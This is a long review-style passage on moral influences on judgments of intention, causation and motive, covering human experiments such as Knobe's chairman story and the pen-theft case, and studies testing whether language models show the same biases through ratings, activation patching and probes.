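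Each model rated each scenario 283 times, to match the number of participants in the earlier research. The researchers varied the temperature at random between 0.85 and 1.15, but kept the wording of the prompt fixed. They averaged the ratings over all samples and scenarios of each kind, and defined the gap as

Δ = (mean rating for bad side effects) − (mean rating for good side effects).

The table gives the results for six models. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

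| Model | Pretrained: bad / good | Gap | Fine-tuned: bad / good | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 / 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 / 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 / 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 / 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 / 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 / 3.76 | 6.07 |

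The main experiment covered Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their gaps were between 0.06 and 0.51 before fine-tuning and between 1.60 and 3.83 afterwards. The other three models were included to check whether size affects the gap. Even the smallest showed a clear gap after fine-tuning, and the largest showed the biggest gap.

For comparison, people in another study gave average ratings of 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones, a gap of 3.15. But only 22 people took part, they rated only 20 of the 80 scenarios, and Raimondi and colleagues treat the result as a rough reference point. Healthy adults in the brain-lesion study by Starita and colleagues had a gap of about 2.5, also on a scale from 0 to 10. The fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models have smaller gaps than either group of people, and the two larger Gemma models have larger ones.

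In the three main models, fine-tuning also raised the ratings for good side effects, to above 6. These models lean towards calling both good and bad side effects intentional, more strongly for bad ones. The asymmetry is weaker than in the chairman story, where three models never called the help intentional. People also give unusually strong answers about the chairman's harm, so models may resemble people in this respect too.

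The large number of samples makes the averages precise for these 80 scenarios, but it is weak evidence of how the models would rate other stories. Huang makes the same point about the 1.35 million trials and treats the dilemma rather than the trial as the unit of evidence.

### Did fine-tuning create the asymmetry?

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the models learned the bias during fine-tuning. The table is consistent with this, but also with the pretrained models being unable to do the task. Picking numbers from 0 to 10 at random would give an average of 5 for both kinds of scenario, and so no gap. The pretrained models' averages were between 3.5 and 5.6, and each model's two averages were nearly equal. A bare question followed by "Answer:" may not be enough to get a considered rating from a model that only continues text.

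Let g be the gap a model would show if its ratings fully expressed its judgments, and let c be the degree to which they do, from 0 to 1. The observed gap is roughly c × g. If g is 3 both before and after fine-tuning, but c rises from 0.1 to 1, the observed gap grows from 0.3 to 3. In that case, the model would already have had the asymmetry before fine-tuning taught it to use the scale.

Raimondi and colleagues partly accept this. They find it striking that pretrained models show so little asymmetry, since the people who wrote their training text presumably have it. They suggest that predicting the next word doesn't require consistent judgments, and that fine-tuning amplifies asymmetries that were already present but suppressed, rather than creating them.

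A control question would help decide between these explanations. Researchers could ask the pretrained model whether Bill knew that the gadget would kill babies, which the story states outright. If the model rates that near 5 as well, we can learn almost nothing from its missing gap about how it judges intention. If it rates Bill's knowledge at 9 or 10 and still shows no gap for what he did intentionally, the case for fine-tuning becomes much stronger. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt could also get pretrained models to use the scale properly.

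The researchers also compared the models' average internal activations for bad and good scenarios. They did this at each layer (one of the successive stages through which a model processes text), at the final position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The difference was small throughout the pretrained models but large in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned ones. This comparison has the same weakness as the ratings, because if a pretrained model isn't computing a rating, information about good and bad may never reach the end of the prompt, even if the model represents it earlier.

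### Copying activations from one model to the other

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to remove the gap. They ran the same scenario through the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the pretrained model's, then let the remaining fine-tuned layers compute the rating. They repeated this for every layer. Replacing the activations at the best layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B.

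They interpret this as evidence that a small set of layers holds the bias, and that changing one of them is enough to eliminate it. But the activations at a given layer carry forward the results of all the layers before it. Copying the pretrained model's activations into the fine-tuned model at layer 15 therefore creates a hybrid, with the pretrained model's first 15 layers and the fine-tuned model's later ones. If this hybrid shows no gap, the later layers can't produce one from the pretrained model's activations. That doesn't place the bias in layer 15 or any other single layer. Copying after the last layer would reduce the gap to about the pretrained level almost by definition, wherever the gap came from.

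Each headline figure is also the smallest of many gaps, since Llama and Mistral have 32 layers each and Gemma 2 9B has 42. Some of those gaps will be small partly by chance, and the researchers chose the layer using the same 80 scenarios on which they report its success. Choosing it on half of the scenarios and testing it on the rest would have been more convincing. A gap of zero could also mean that the altered model gives every scenario the same number.

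To check that the models still worked, Raimondi and colleagues ran them on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average scores fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points compared with the fine-tuned models, so copying didn't cause a general breakdown. On some tests, however, it undid most of what fine-tuning had changed:

| Model and test | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | After copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
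| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 46.1% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU (academic knowledge) | 59.5% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 45.1% | 54.1% | 53.4% |

In the first three rows, the hybrid is much closer to the pretrained model than to the fine-tuned one. Copying may have removed the asymmetry along with other effects of fine-tuning, possibly including the ability to rate scenarios sensibly. The control question about what Bill knew would help here too, since a hybrid that had lost only a moral bias should still answer it correctly.

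### Is the machinery moral?

Even if fine-tuned models do judge bad side effects differently, the cause might not be specifically moral. Killing babies is morally wrong, but it is also a bad outcome, and a model might react the same way to any bad outcome.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for parts of models that deal specifically with morality. They studied seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each in a pretrained and a fine-tuned version. They used pairs of short phrases that differ by only a few words. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involve a different standard, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip) or manners (greeting or avoiding the host at a party). Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories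 rated the pairs, and 227 pairs met the researchers' criteria.

The models completed sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is", with or without "morally" at the end. The researchers scored each completion by the probability of words like "right" and "good" minus the probability of words like "wrong" and "bad". They then examined the attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. They ran the worse phrase of a pair while copying the output of one head from the better phrase, and recorded how much the score changed. If e(h) is the change for head h, that head's share of the total effect is

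share(h) = |e(h)| / Σ |e(h′)|, where the sum runs over all the heads in the model.

For each model, the researchers had already chosen ten heads using a separate set of moral phrases. If these heads were specifically moral, they should have had a larger share on the new moral pairs than on the pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it, so the heads contributed just as much to non-moral judgments, such as those about forgotten tents and rude guests. Removing the heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by between a fifth and a quarter.

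When the sentence did not include "morally", the same heads also contributed as much for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and there is no conduct to judge. So they seem to respond to good and bad in general, at least when people are involved.

The models can usually identify which standard is at stake. When Liga and colleagues asked what each phrase was a matter of, the models favoured the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time. The researchers also removed a direction associated with moral words from the activations of eight of the models. This weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2% to 11% in seven of them, and affected other judgments less or not at all. Specifically moral information has some influence on moral verdicts, but those verdicts depend mostly on processing that other judgments share.

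Liga and colleagues didn't ask about intention, so we don't know whether the same heads affect intentionality ratings. If they do, models should show an asymmetry for side effects that are foolish, rude or ugly. For example, a chairman might start a program that he knows will make the office hideous, or one that he knows will make it beautiful, without caring about either effect. Models should rate making the office hideous as more intentional. People sometimes show this asymmetry for harmless costs, such as the extra dollar for the smoothie. Raimondi and colleagues used only morally good and bad side effects, so we can't tell from their experiment whether models have a moral bias or react to anything good or bad.

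The study also bears on whether fine-tuning created the asymmetry. In every model, including the pretrained ones, the better phrase scored clearly higher in at least 57 of the 80 moral pairs. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B had given Raimondi's good and bad scenarios almost the same ratings, but it does distinguish good conduct from bad when the task is to complete a sentence. This makes it more plausible that the rating task explains the similar ratings.

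Fine-tuning also largely preserved how the work was divided among the heads. The heads' shares in each pretrained model correlated with those in its fine-tuned version at between 0.87 and 0.97. The fine-tuned models received plain text without their usual chat format, which may have hidden some changes. Still, models seem to learn during pretraining how to evaluate conduct. Fine-tuning could nevertheless have connected that evaluation to ratings of intention. Researchers could test this by changing the relevant heads and measuring intentionality ratings, both before and after fine-tuning.

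*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments that altered how five small open models represent a person's intention. The models' judgments of blame and responsibility shifted as psychological theory predicts, most consistently when the change was made between 60% and 80% of the way through the model. So these models use information about intention when they assign blame, as the theory says people do. The side-effect effect requires influence in the opposite direction, from the evaluation to the intention. Both this study and Raimondi's point to the middle and later layers, but models process a great deal of meaning there, so this overlap is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

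### Stories the models already know

Knobe's story has been famous for two decades, and models' training data almost certainly includes it many times, along with the results and the arguments about them. A model that calls the chairman's harm intentional may be repeating what was written about the experiment.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B changed their moral ratings less than people did when a small rewording changed what a scenario meant. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words in each. In one, a man who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" now does so "to shave him". They asked people and models to rate how ethical each act was, from −4 to 4, and warned them that odd wordings were not mistakes. People's average rating for the beard scenario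 rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 scenarios, ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points for people, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini.

These ratings measured how ethical an act was, not whether it was intentional, and newer models may be better at picking up small changes in wording. But the same method would work for the chairman story. Researchers could change a few words so that the program harms competitors' profits, or so that the chairman only learns about the damage afterwards. A model that still called the harm intentional in the second case would be relying on the familiar version of the story, since nobody can knowingly accept an effect they haven't heard of.

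Memorization can't easily explain all of Raimondi's results, because the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model were trained on the same pretraining text, and only the fine-tuned ones showed a clear gap. But fine-tuning may make a model better at using what it memorized.

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang et al., 2026) comes closest to a test of this asymmetry on recent models. It reran twelve classic experiments, including Knobe's chairman and lieutenant stories, on ten models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. It used the original sample sizes and tried several ways of asking the model to play a participant. The main score, which averaged only 0.40, is roughly the probability that the model's answers and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists.

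The models recognised most of the studies, but disguising or rewording the tasks changed the score by no more than 5.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that memorisation isn't a serious problem, since a model reciting known results would have scored much higher. That is reasonable for the twelve experiments together, but a model could still recite one famous result while failing to reproduce the others.

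The published scores combine Knobe's experiments with three other studies in social psychology. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.67 on this group when given a participant's age, gender and education. Since models tended either to reproduce an effect closely or to miss it almost completely, Gemini could have reached that average with or without reproducing the side-effect effect.

No published study seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 for the side-effect effect. Huang's experiments include some powerful recent models, but the models had to judge which course of action is right in a dilemma, not whether someone brought about a side effect intentionally. The clearest results still come from chatbots released in 2023 and from open models with at most 27 billion parameters.

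## How norms and blame affect judgments of cause

People's judgments about what caused an event also depend on who was breaking a rule, even though cause seems more like a plain question of fact than intention does. To judge intention, people have to guess at the person's state of mind.

### The missing pens

In a story by Knobe and Ben Fraser, the receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens, and the receptionist keeps emailing the professors reminders of the rule. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

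If either Professor Smith or the assistant had left a pen on the desk, there would have been no problem, so their acts made the same difference. Hitchcock and Knobe report in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that readers still judged the two differently. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), readers gave the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem an average rating of 5.2. Other readers gave the same statement about the assistant an average of 2.8.

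Readers seem to respond to the rule itself, not to how often each group takes pens. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two further versions of the story. In one, the department let everyone take pens, and readers were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In the other, the rule barred professors but not assistants, although professors always took pens and assistants never did. Readers still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't.

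People's judgments of cause also vary with their moral views. In a study of abortion and euthanasia that Icard and colleagues cite, people with opposing moral views gave opposing answers about what the person who performed the act had caused.

Readers of the pen story can agree on all the facts, including that both acts were necessary. Norms affect which act they call the cause, much as people say a match caused a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen.

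### Imagining that someone had kept the rule

Hitchcock and Knobe explain this by how people imagine alternatives. When something abnormal happens, people tend to think about what would have happened if things had been more normal. A student who fails a test might imagine having drunk less the night before, but probably wouldn't imagine a lion eating the teacher. "Normal" here covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen.

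Readers of the pen story imagine Smith obeying the rule instead. The receptionist would then have had a pen, so they call Smith's act a cause. She would also have had one if the assistant hadn't taken a pen, but readers may never think of that, because the assistant did nothing unusual.

On this view, it is reasonable to single out the person who broke the rule. The department could stop the problem from happening again by making Smith obey the rule, or by letting Smith keep taking pens and denying them to the assistant. Both would work, but changing what Smith does makes more sense, and calling Smith the cause draws attention to that option.

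Icard and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. Suppose someone repeatedly imagines how things might have gone, and in a proportion P(C) of these scenarios, act C takes place. In those scenarios, they check whether C would be enough to produce the outcome. In the rest, they check whether the outcome would have failed to occur without C. The causal strength of C is the share of checks that it passes:

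strength(C) = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) measures how readily people imagine C, so it is higher for acts that are common or permitted.

Let A be the other person's act. If the outcome requires both acts, C's necessity is 1, and its sufficiency is P(A) because C is enough only when A also takes place. If either act would have been enough, C's sufficiency is 1, and its necessity is 0 because A happened anyway. The formula then reduces to P(C).

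Suppose, with made-up figures, that people imagine a permitted act in 80% of scenarios and a forbidden one in 20%.

| | Outcome requires both acts | Either act is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professor, when only professors are barred | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Assistant, when only professors are barred | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Either person, when both may take pens | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The middle column reproduces the original result. The last column shows the opposite prediction, that people should see Professor Smith as *less* of a cause because he broke the rule. If one missing pen had been enough to cause the problem, it would have happened even if Smith had obeyed the rule, because the assistant took a pen too. Smith obeying the rule is the alternative that people most readily imagine, so he would seem to have made no difference.

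To test this, Icard and colleagues used four stories about Billy and Suzy. In one, a boss tells Suzy to come in at exactly nine and tells Billy to stay away. Both arrive at nine and set off a motion detector, which in one version responds only to two people and in the other responds to one. The researchers also used versions in which Billy may come in. They analysed answers from 426 people, who rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome:

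| | Billy breaks a rule | Billy breaks no rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome requires both people | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Either person is enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |

A second experiment used acts or events that were unusual but not forbidden and found the same reversal. A later study of 1,008 people, by a group including Knobe and Icard, supported the formula's further prediction that when an outcome requires two people's acts, breaking a rule raises one person's causal rating more if the other person is also breaking a rule.

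### The wish to blame

Alicke argued that blame distorts judgments of cause before making a similar argument about intention. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) describes an experiment in which a speeding driver has an accident while hurrying to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or a vial of cocaine. People named the driver as the primary cause of the accident more often when he was hurrying to hide the cocaine.

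The driver's reason for speeding doesn't change what the speeding caused. On Alicke's account, people want to blame the driver with the cocaine, so they exaggerate his part in the accident. In *Causation, Norm Violation and Culpable Control*, Alicke, Rose and Bloom extended this account to the experiments on norms, arguing that judgments of cause reflect a desire to praise or denigrate the people involved.

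The driver breaks the same speed limit in both versions, which is a problem for the counterfactual account if only the broken rule matters. Its defenders could say that rushing to hide cocaine is more abnormal than rushing to hide a present, so people find it easier to imagine the driver not doing it. That may be right, but if any bad motive can make an act abnormal, the two accounts become hard to tell apart.

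The reversal is the best evidence for separating the effect of norms from the effect of blame. Billy is just as disobedient when one person is enough to set off the detector as when it takes two. If blame determined judgments of cause, his disobedience should raise his causal rating in both cases, or at least not lower it.

In a study of 3,422 people, Hitchcock and Knobe also tested norm violations that nobody would blame anyone for. In one story, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Readers rated the red wire's contact 4.9 as a cause and the black wire's 2.7, though they presumably didn't blame the red wire. In another story, a patient can get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign a form. The doctor signs despite a hospital policy against using the drug for this condition, and the patient recovers.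 Readers rated the doctor's decision 3.9 as a cause of the recovery and the pharmacist's 2.5. Readers who wanted to denigrate the doctor should have rated the doctor's decision lower, to withhold credit for the recovery. But 3.9 is just below the midpoint of the scale, so on average readers didn't quite agree that the doctor's decision had caused the recovery.

The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same differences in both stories. This makes it less likely that people were confusing "caused" with "is to blame for".

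Blame may still have some influence. In one story about Billy, the outcome was good, and breaking a rule raised his causal rating less than it did in the other stories where the outcome required both acts. Alicke and colleagues had seen this pattern before. Icard and colleagues suggested that people may be reluctant to credit someone who behaves badly with a good result, and they accepted that both processes could be at work. I think the counterfactual account explains more of the evidence and blame is an additional influence.

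### Norms and cause in language models

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 144 stories about causes from 20 earlier papers. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. Most people say Billy caused it to break.

The researchers labelled each story for six factors:

- whether the outcome required all the events or any one of them was enough
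- whether the event was normal or abnormal
- whether the norm concerned what people should do or what usually happens
- whether the person knew they were doing something abnormal
- whether the person acted or failed to act
- whether the event came early or late

Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story. The researchers sorted the stories into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", which meant that between 40% and 60% of people said yes. GPT-4 matched people's answers most often, but on only 43.1% of the stories. A model that always answered "no" would have matched on 35%.

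The researchers measured each factor's effect by subtracting the average probability of a "yes" in stories without it from the average in stories with it. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to say yes when the event was abnormal. The difference was larger for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, while the smallest models showed no such tendency. People also tended to choose events that broke a rule about what should happen. GPT-4 and the first version of Claude did too, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT strongly favored events that were merely unusual. These comparisons are rough because stories that differ in one factor may also differ in others.

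The larger models usually understood the stories. The researchers checked ten stories on which GPT-4 had disagreed with people and found that it hadn't misstated the facts in any of them, whereas a much smaller model had done so in eight out of ten. GPT-4 apparently differed from people in how it weighed the facts.

Almeida and colleagues gave the stories about Billy and Suzy to the same four models they had tested on Knobe's chairman. When the outcome required both acts, all four rated Billy as more of a cause if he was breaking a rule, though Claude 2.1's result could have been due to chance. When either act alone was enough, the effect of breaking a rule differed between models. The table gives this effect as the difference between the average ratings divided by their typical spread. I calculated the figure for people from the averages and spreads that Icard and colleagues report.

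| When either act is enough | Effect of breaking a rule | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | −0.47 | |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.48 | −1.44 to 0.19 |
| Llama 2 Chat | −0.33 | −0.91 to 0.26 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 | 0.08 to 1.35 |
| GPT-4 | 1.20 | 0.58 to 1.82 |

Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 seem to show the human reversal, but both intervals include zero, so there may be no effect. The results are clearer for GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which both rated Billy as more of a cause when he broke the rule, even though Suzy would have set off the detector without him.

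We would expect this if something like blame drove their answers. But these models could also have given too little weight to how the two acts combined. GPT-4 did take some account of this, since breaking the rule had a larger effect on its answers when the outcome required both acts. Each model gave only about 25 answers for each combination of causal structure and rule-breaking, spread over four stories, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

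Newer models may handle causal structure better. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested people and four models on problems in which two causes can produce one effect. If the effect has occurred, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely. GPT-4o and Claude made this inference, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested drew this inference more strongly than people do. Neither study involved rule-breaking, so a model that does well on these problems could still overrate a rule-breaker's causal role.

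### Outcomes, blame and the form of the question

A bad outcome can also change how people judge what came before it. In experiments by Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń, people estimated how likely an accident was, then learned whether it had happened. Those who learned that it had then rated the accident as more likely, and the person involved as more negligent and more to blame, than those who learned that nothing had gone wrong.

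Almeida and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, with much larger effects than in people. On the measure used in the table above, these models' effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, while the largest effect in people was 0.83. The models' effects were larger partly because their answers varied less. Gemini Pro also raised its probability estimates, but it gave only 28 usable answers.

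An accident is some evidence that the situation was dangerous, so raising the estimate of the risk isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment also had no version with a good outcome, so we can't tell whether the models reacted to something bad happening or to anything happening. However, when each model saw both outcomes side by side, GPT-4 put the objective probability of the accident at 50% for both in all 99 of its usable answers, but still assigned more blame and punishment when the accident happened. At least in that format, GPT-4 kept its estimate of the risk separate from its moral verdict. Llama 2 did not, and most of the outcome's effects on its judgments grew when it saw both outcomes.

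Blame verdicts can also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing a trivial detail, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about the same rate as asking the same model twice. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

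The format of the question mattered even more. The researchers varied whether the explanation came before the verdict and where in the prompt the instructions appeared. Verdicts agreed across these formats only 67.6% of the time. Agreement might be higher on a typical mix of posts, because the researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, including "no one at fault", which was the least stable.

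Although these verdicts were about blame rather than cause, they are a reason for caution about the causal results. Almeida and colleagues asked only for numbers, in a single format, but Nie and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt and found that the choice of prompt changed how strongly abnormal events affected a model's answers.

### Readings that never come to mind

None of these experiments asked a model what a request meant. But the counterfactual account suggests that morality could affect interpretation without involving blame. If people tend to imagine normal alternatives, they may never consider some of the immoral ones.

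The psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman found something similar when they asked people what was possible. People who had to answer quickly called immoral acts impossible more often than people who had time to reflect. With more time, they would presumably have recognized that such acts are possible, but people seem to leave immoral acts out of the options they consider by default.

Suppose a model interprets the landlord's request for help getting a tenant out by generating five possible readings, and 5 in every 100 landlords who send this message want to harass the tenant. If the model generates each reading independently and in proportion to how common it is, the chance that the harassment reading appears at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the reading's immorality lowers its chance of being generated each time from 5% to 1%, the chance that it appears at least once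 falls to about 5%. The model can't weigh the evidence for a reading it hasn't generated.

Overlooking immoral readings would make a model too trusting, whereas blame would tend to make it too suspicious. The same model might overlook harassment when it has to generate the possible readings itself, but overestimate the probability of harassment once someone mentions it. Models may also differ from people because developers train them to watch for harmful requests, which could make immoral readings come up more often.

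The experiments on models described above can't show which of these happens, because their stories state what everyone did. To test this directly, researchers could ask a model to list what the landlord might mean, then compare how often it lists harassment with how often it lists an equally rare innocent reading, such as moving the tenant out temporarily for repairs. Asking the model to rate both readings would show whether it judges harassment differently when given both.

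Researchers could also adapt a task that asks only for the next word, which would suit pretrained models. In *Moral Values Reveal the Causality Implicit in Verb Meaning*, Niemi, Hartshorne and colleagues (2020) showed people unfinished sentences such as "Bob coerced Amy because" and asked whether "he" or "she" would come next. In three separate samples, people who cared more about loyalty, authority and purity more often chose the pronoun for the person harmed. The task measures whom people expect to be presented as the cause, not what a speaker wants.

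## Which motives language models read into people

A landlord's message may not reveal their motive, so a model often has to go beyond the stated facts to attribute one. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story about a whistleblower to study how models infer motives.

In the story, a physician called Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for services that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet, tells the hospital's compliance department, tells the authorities or tells a national newspaper. The story doesn't explain why. Readers then rate twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), three for each of four motives:

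- duty, such as "Dr Bauer wanted to do the right thing"
- concern for others, such as wanting to help them
- self-interest, such as wanting to gain an advantage
- a wish to harm, such as wanting to humiliate others

The human ratings came from two German samples. One group of 125 people read about the events as if they had just happened in their own team, and another group of 742 read that they had heard about the events later. Wu and Shi gave the same material to Gemma 4 12B, an open model whose activations they could examine, and to four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). They also used the ratings that five other models gave in an earlier study, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026). Each prompt told the model to answer as a German of a particular age and gender.

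### More concern and less malice

When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all ten models rated concern for others higher than people did, and self-interest and the wish to harm lower. Gemma rated concern 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did, depending on where Dr Bauer reported the fraud, and self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. Its ratings of duty were close to people's when Dr Bauer told the compliance department, but 1.36 points higher when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper.

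People rated the wish to harm highest for the newspaper report, at about 3.7, compared with about 2 for the report to the compliance department. Gemma also rated this motive highest for the newspaper report, but lower than people did.

Wu and Dreher would have missed most of these differences if they had compared only moral verdicts, because their five models ranked Dr Bauer's moral character across the four versions much as people did. Every model rated a physician who reported the fraud as more concerned for others than one who kept quiet, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, but people in the smaller sample saw no more concern in the one who reported it. People who saw a wish to harm also judged Dr Bauer's character more harshly. This association was weaker in four of the five models, though the models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which may have weakened it artificially.

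### Putting activations and ratings on one scale

A model might give malice a low rating because it represents little malice. Or it might represent malice but leave it out of the answer, perhaps because fine-tuning discouraged it from speaking ill of people who report fraud. Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with probes of its activations to find out which explanation was right.

Each motive has its own probe, trained on texts about 70 everyday events. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. The four versions differ only in the last sentence, which gives Tom's motive: he believes in respecting rules, worries about the dog being alone all day, hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. Since Tom does the same thing in every version, a probe can't identify the motive from his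 action.

A probe's output has no natural unit, so it can't be compared directly with a rating from 1 to 6. Wu and Shi solved this by measuring both against the same texts. They treated duty and the wish to harm as opposites, and did the same with concern and self-interest. If x is the reading for Dr Bauer, the rescaled value is

(x − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive).

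A value of 1 is therefore the average for texts that state the motive, and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. In a made-up example, if Gemma's average rating for duty is 5 on texts that state duty and 2 on texts that state a wish to harm, a rating of 4.4 for Dr Bauer becomes (4.4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.8. If the probe's output, rescaled in the same way, is 0.3, Gemma has reported more duty than the probe detected.

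Both readings came from the position in the prompt where Gemma was about to answer. Gemma didn't have to produce a single number, because Wu and Shi averaged the ratings from 1 to 6 according to the probability it gave each of them. They had chosen two versions of the story in advance for the main test:

| Motive | Told compliance: probe | Told compliance: rating | Told authorities: probe | Told authorities: rating |
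| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings for duty and concern were well above the probes' readings. It even rated duty higher for Dr Bauer than for characters whose texts say outright that they acted from duty. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the differences were small and the margins of error included zero. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma adds virtue when it answers and isn't hiding malice.

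The evidence for added virtue is good because the gaps are large and remained when Wu and Shi tried two other ways of choosing the zero point.

The claim about malice is less secure. For the wish to harm, Gemma's ratings were 0.12 and 0.15 units below the probe, as we would expect if Gemma were suppressing its ratings. One unit is 2.3 to 2.7 rating points, so a gap of 0.15 is about 0.4 points. Gemma's ratings for this motive were only 0.47 to 0.97 points below people's, so suppression could still account for a fair part of the difference.

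The probes also differed in how well they detected motives that the story only implied. When Wu and Shi added a reason for Dr Bauer to resent Dr Schmitt, the probe for the wish to harm rose by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. When they made the two physicians rivals for a position, the rating for self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe rose by only 0.03. The self-interest probe may therefore miss self-interest that the model infers.

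Wu and Shi acknowledge that their probe measures only one direction in the model's activations, defined by texts they wrote, so a reading near zero doesn't show that the model has no information about malice. They wrote those texts with help from a language model, although three volunteers who checked them agreed with the intended motive 98% of the time. They examined the activations of only one model, and the Claude models, which gave similar ratings, could have arrived at them differently.

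The experiment doesn't establish whether fine-tuning caused the pattern. Pretrained Gemma's average ratings for stated and opposite motives were only about half a point apart, so its ratings are hard to interpret, as were the pretrained models' ratings of side effects. The probe found no more of a wish to harm in the pretrained model than in the fine-tuned one, so it gave no sign that fine-tuning had removed such a wish.

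### Motives in free answers

Rating scales suggest motives that a reader might not have thought of. In a related study, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues had given customers misleading advice, and explained in their own words why he kept quiet or reported it. Wu and Shi had Gemma complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified all the answers without being told which came from people. An answer could contain several of the four motives or none.

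| What Stephan did | Who answered | Duty | Concern | Self-interest | Wish to harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept quiet | People | 2.1% | 53.2% | 80.9% | 8.5% |
| | Gemma | 2% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| Told compliance | People | 72.5% | 49.0% | 33.3% | 11.8% |
| | Gemma | 35% | 87% | 44% | 0% |
| Told the regulator | People | 74.1% | 53.7% | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| | Gemma | 35% | 19% | 4% | 0% |
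| Told a newspaper | People | 44.9% | 34.7% | 28.6% | 16.3% |
| | Gemma | 25% | 34% | 5% | 1% |

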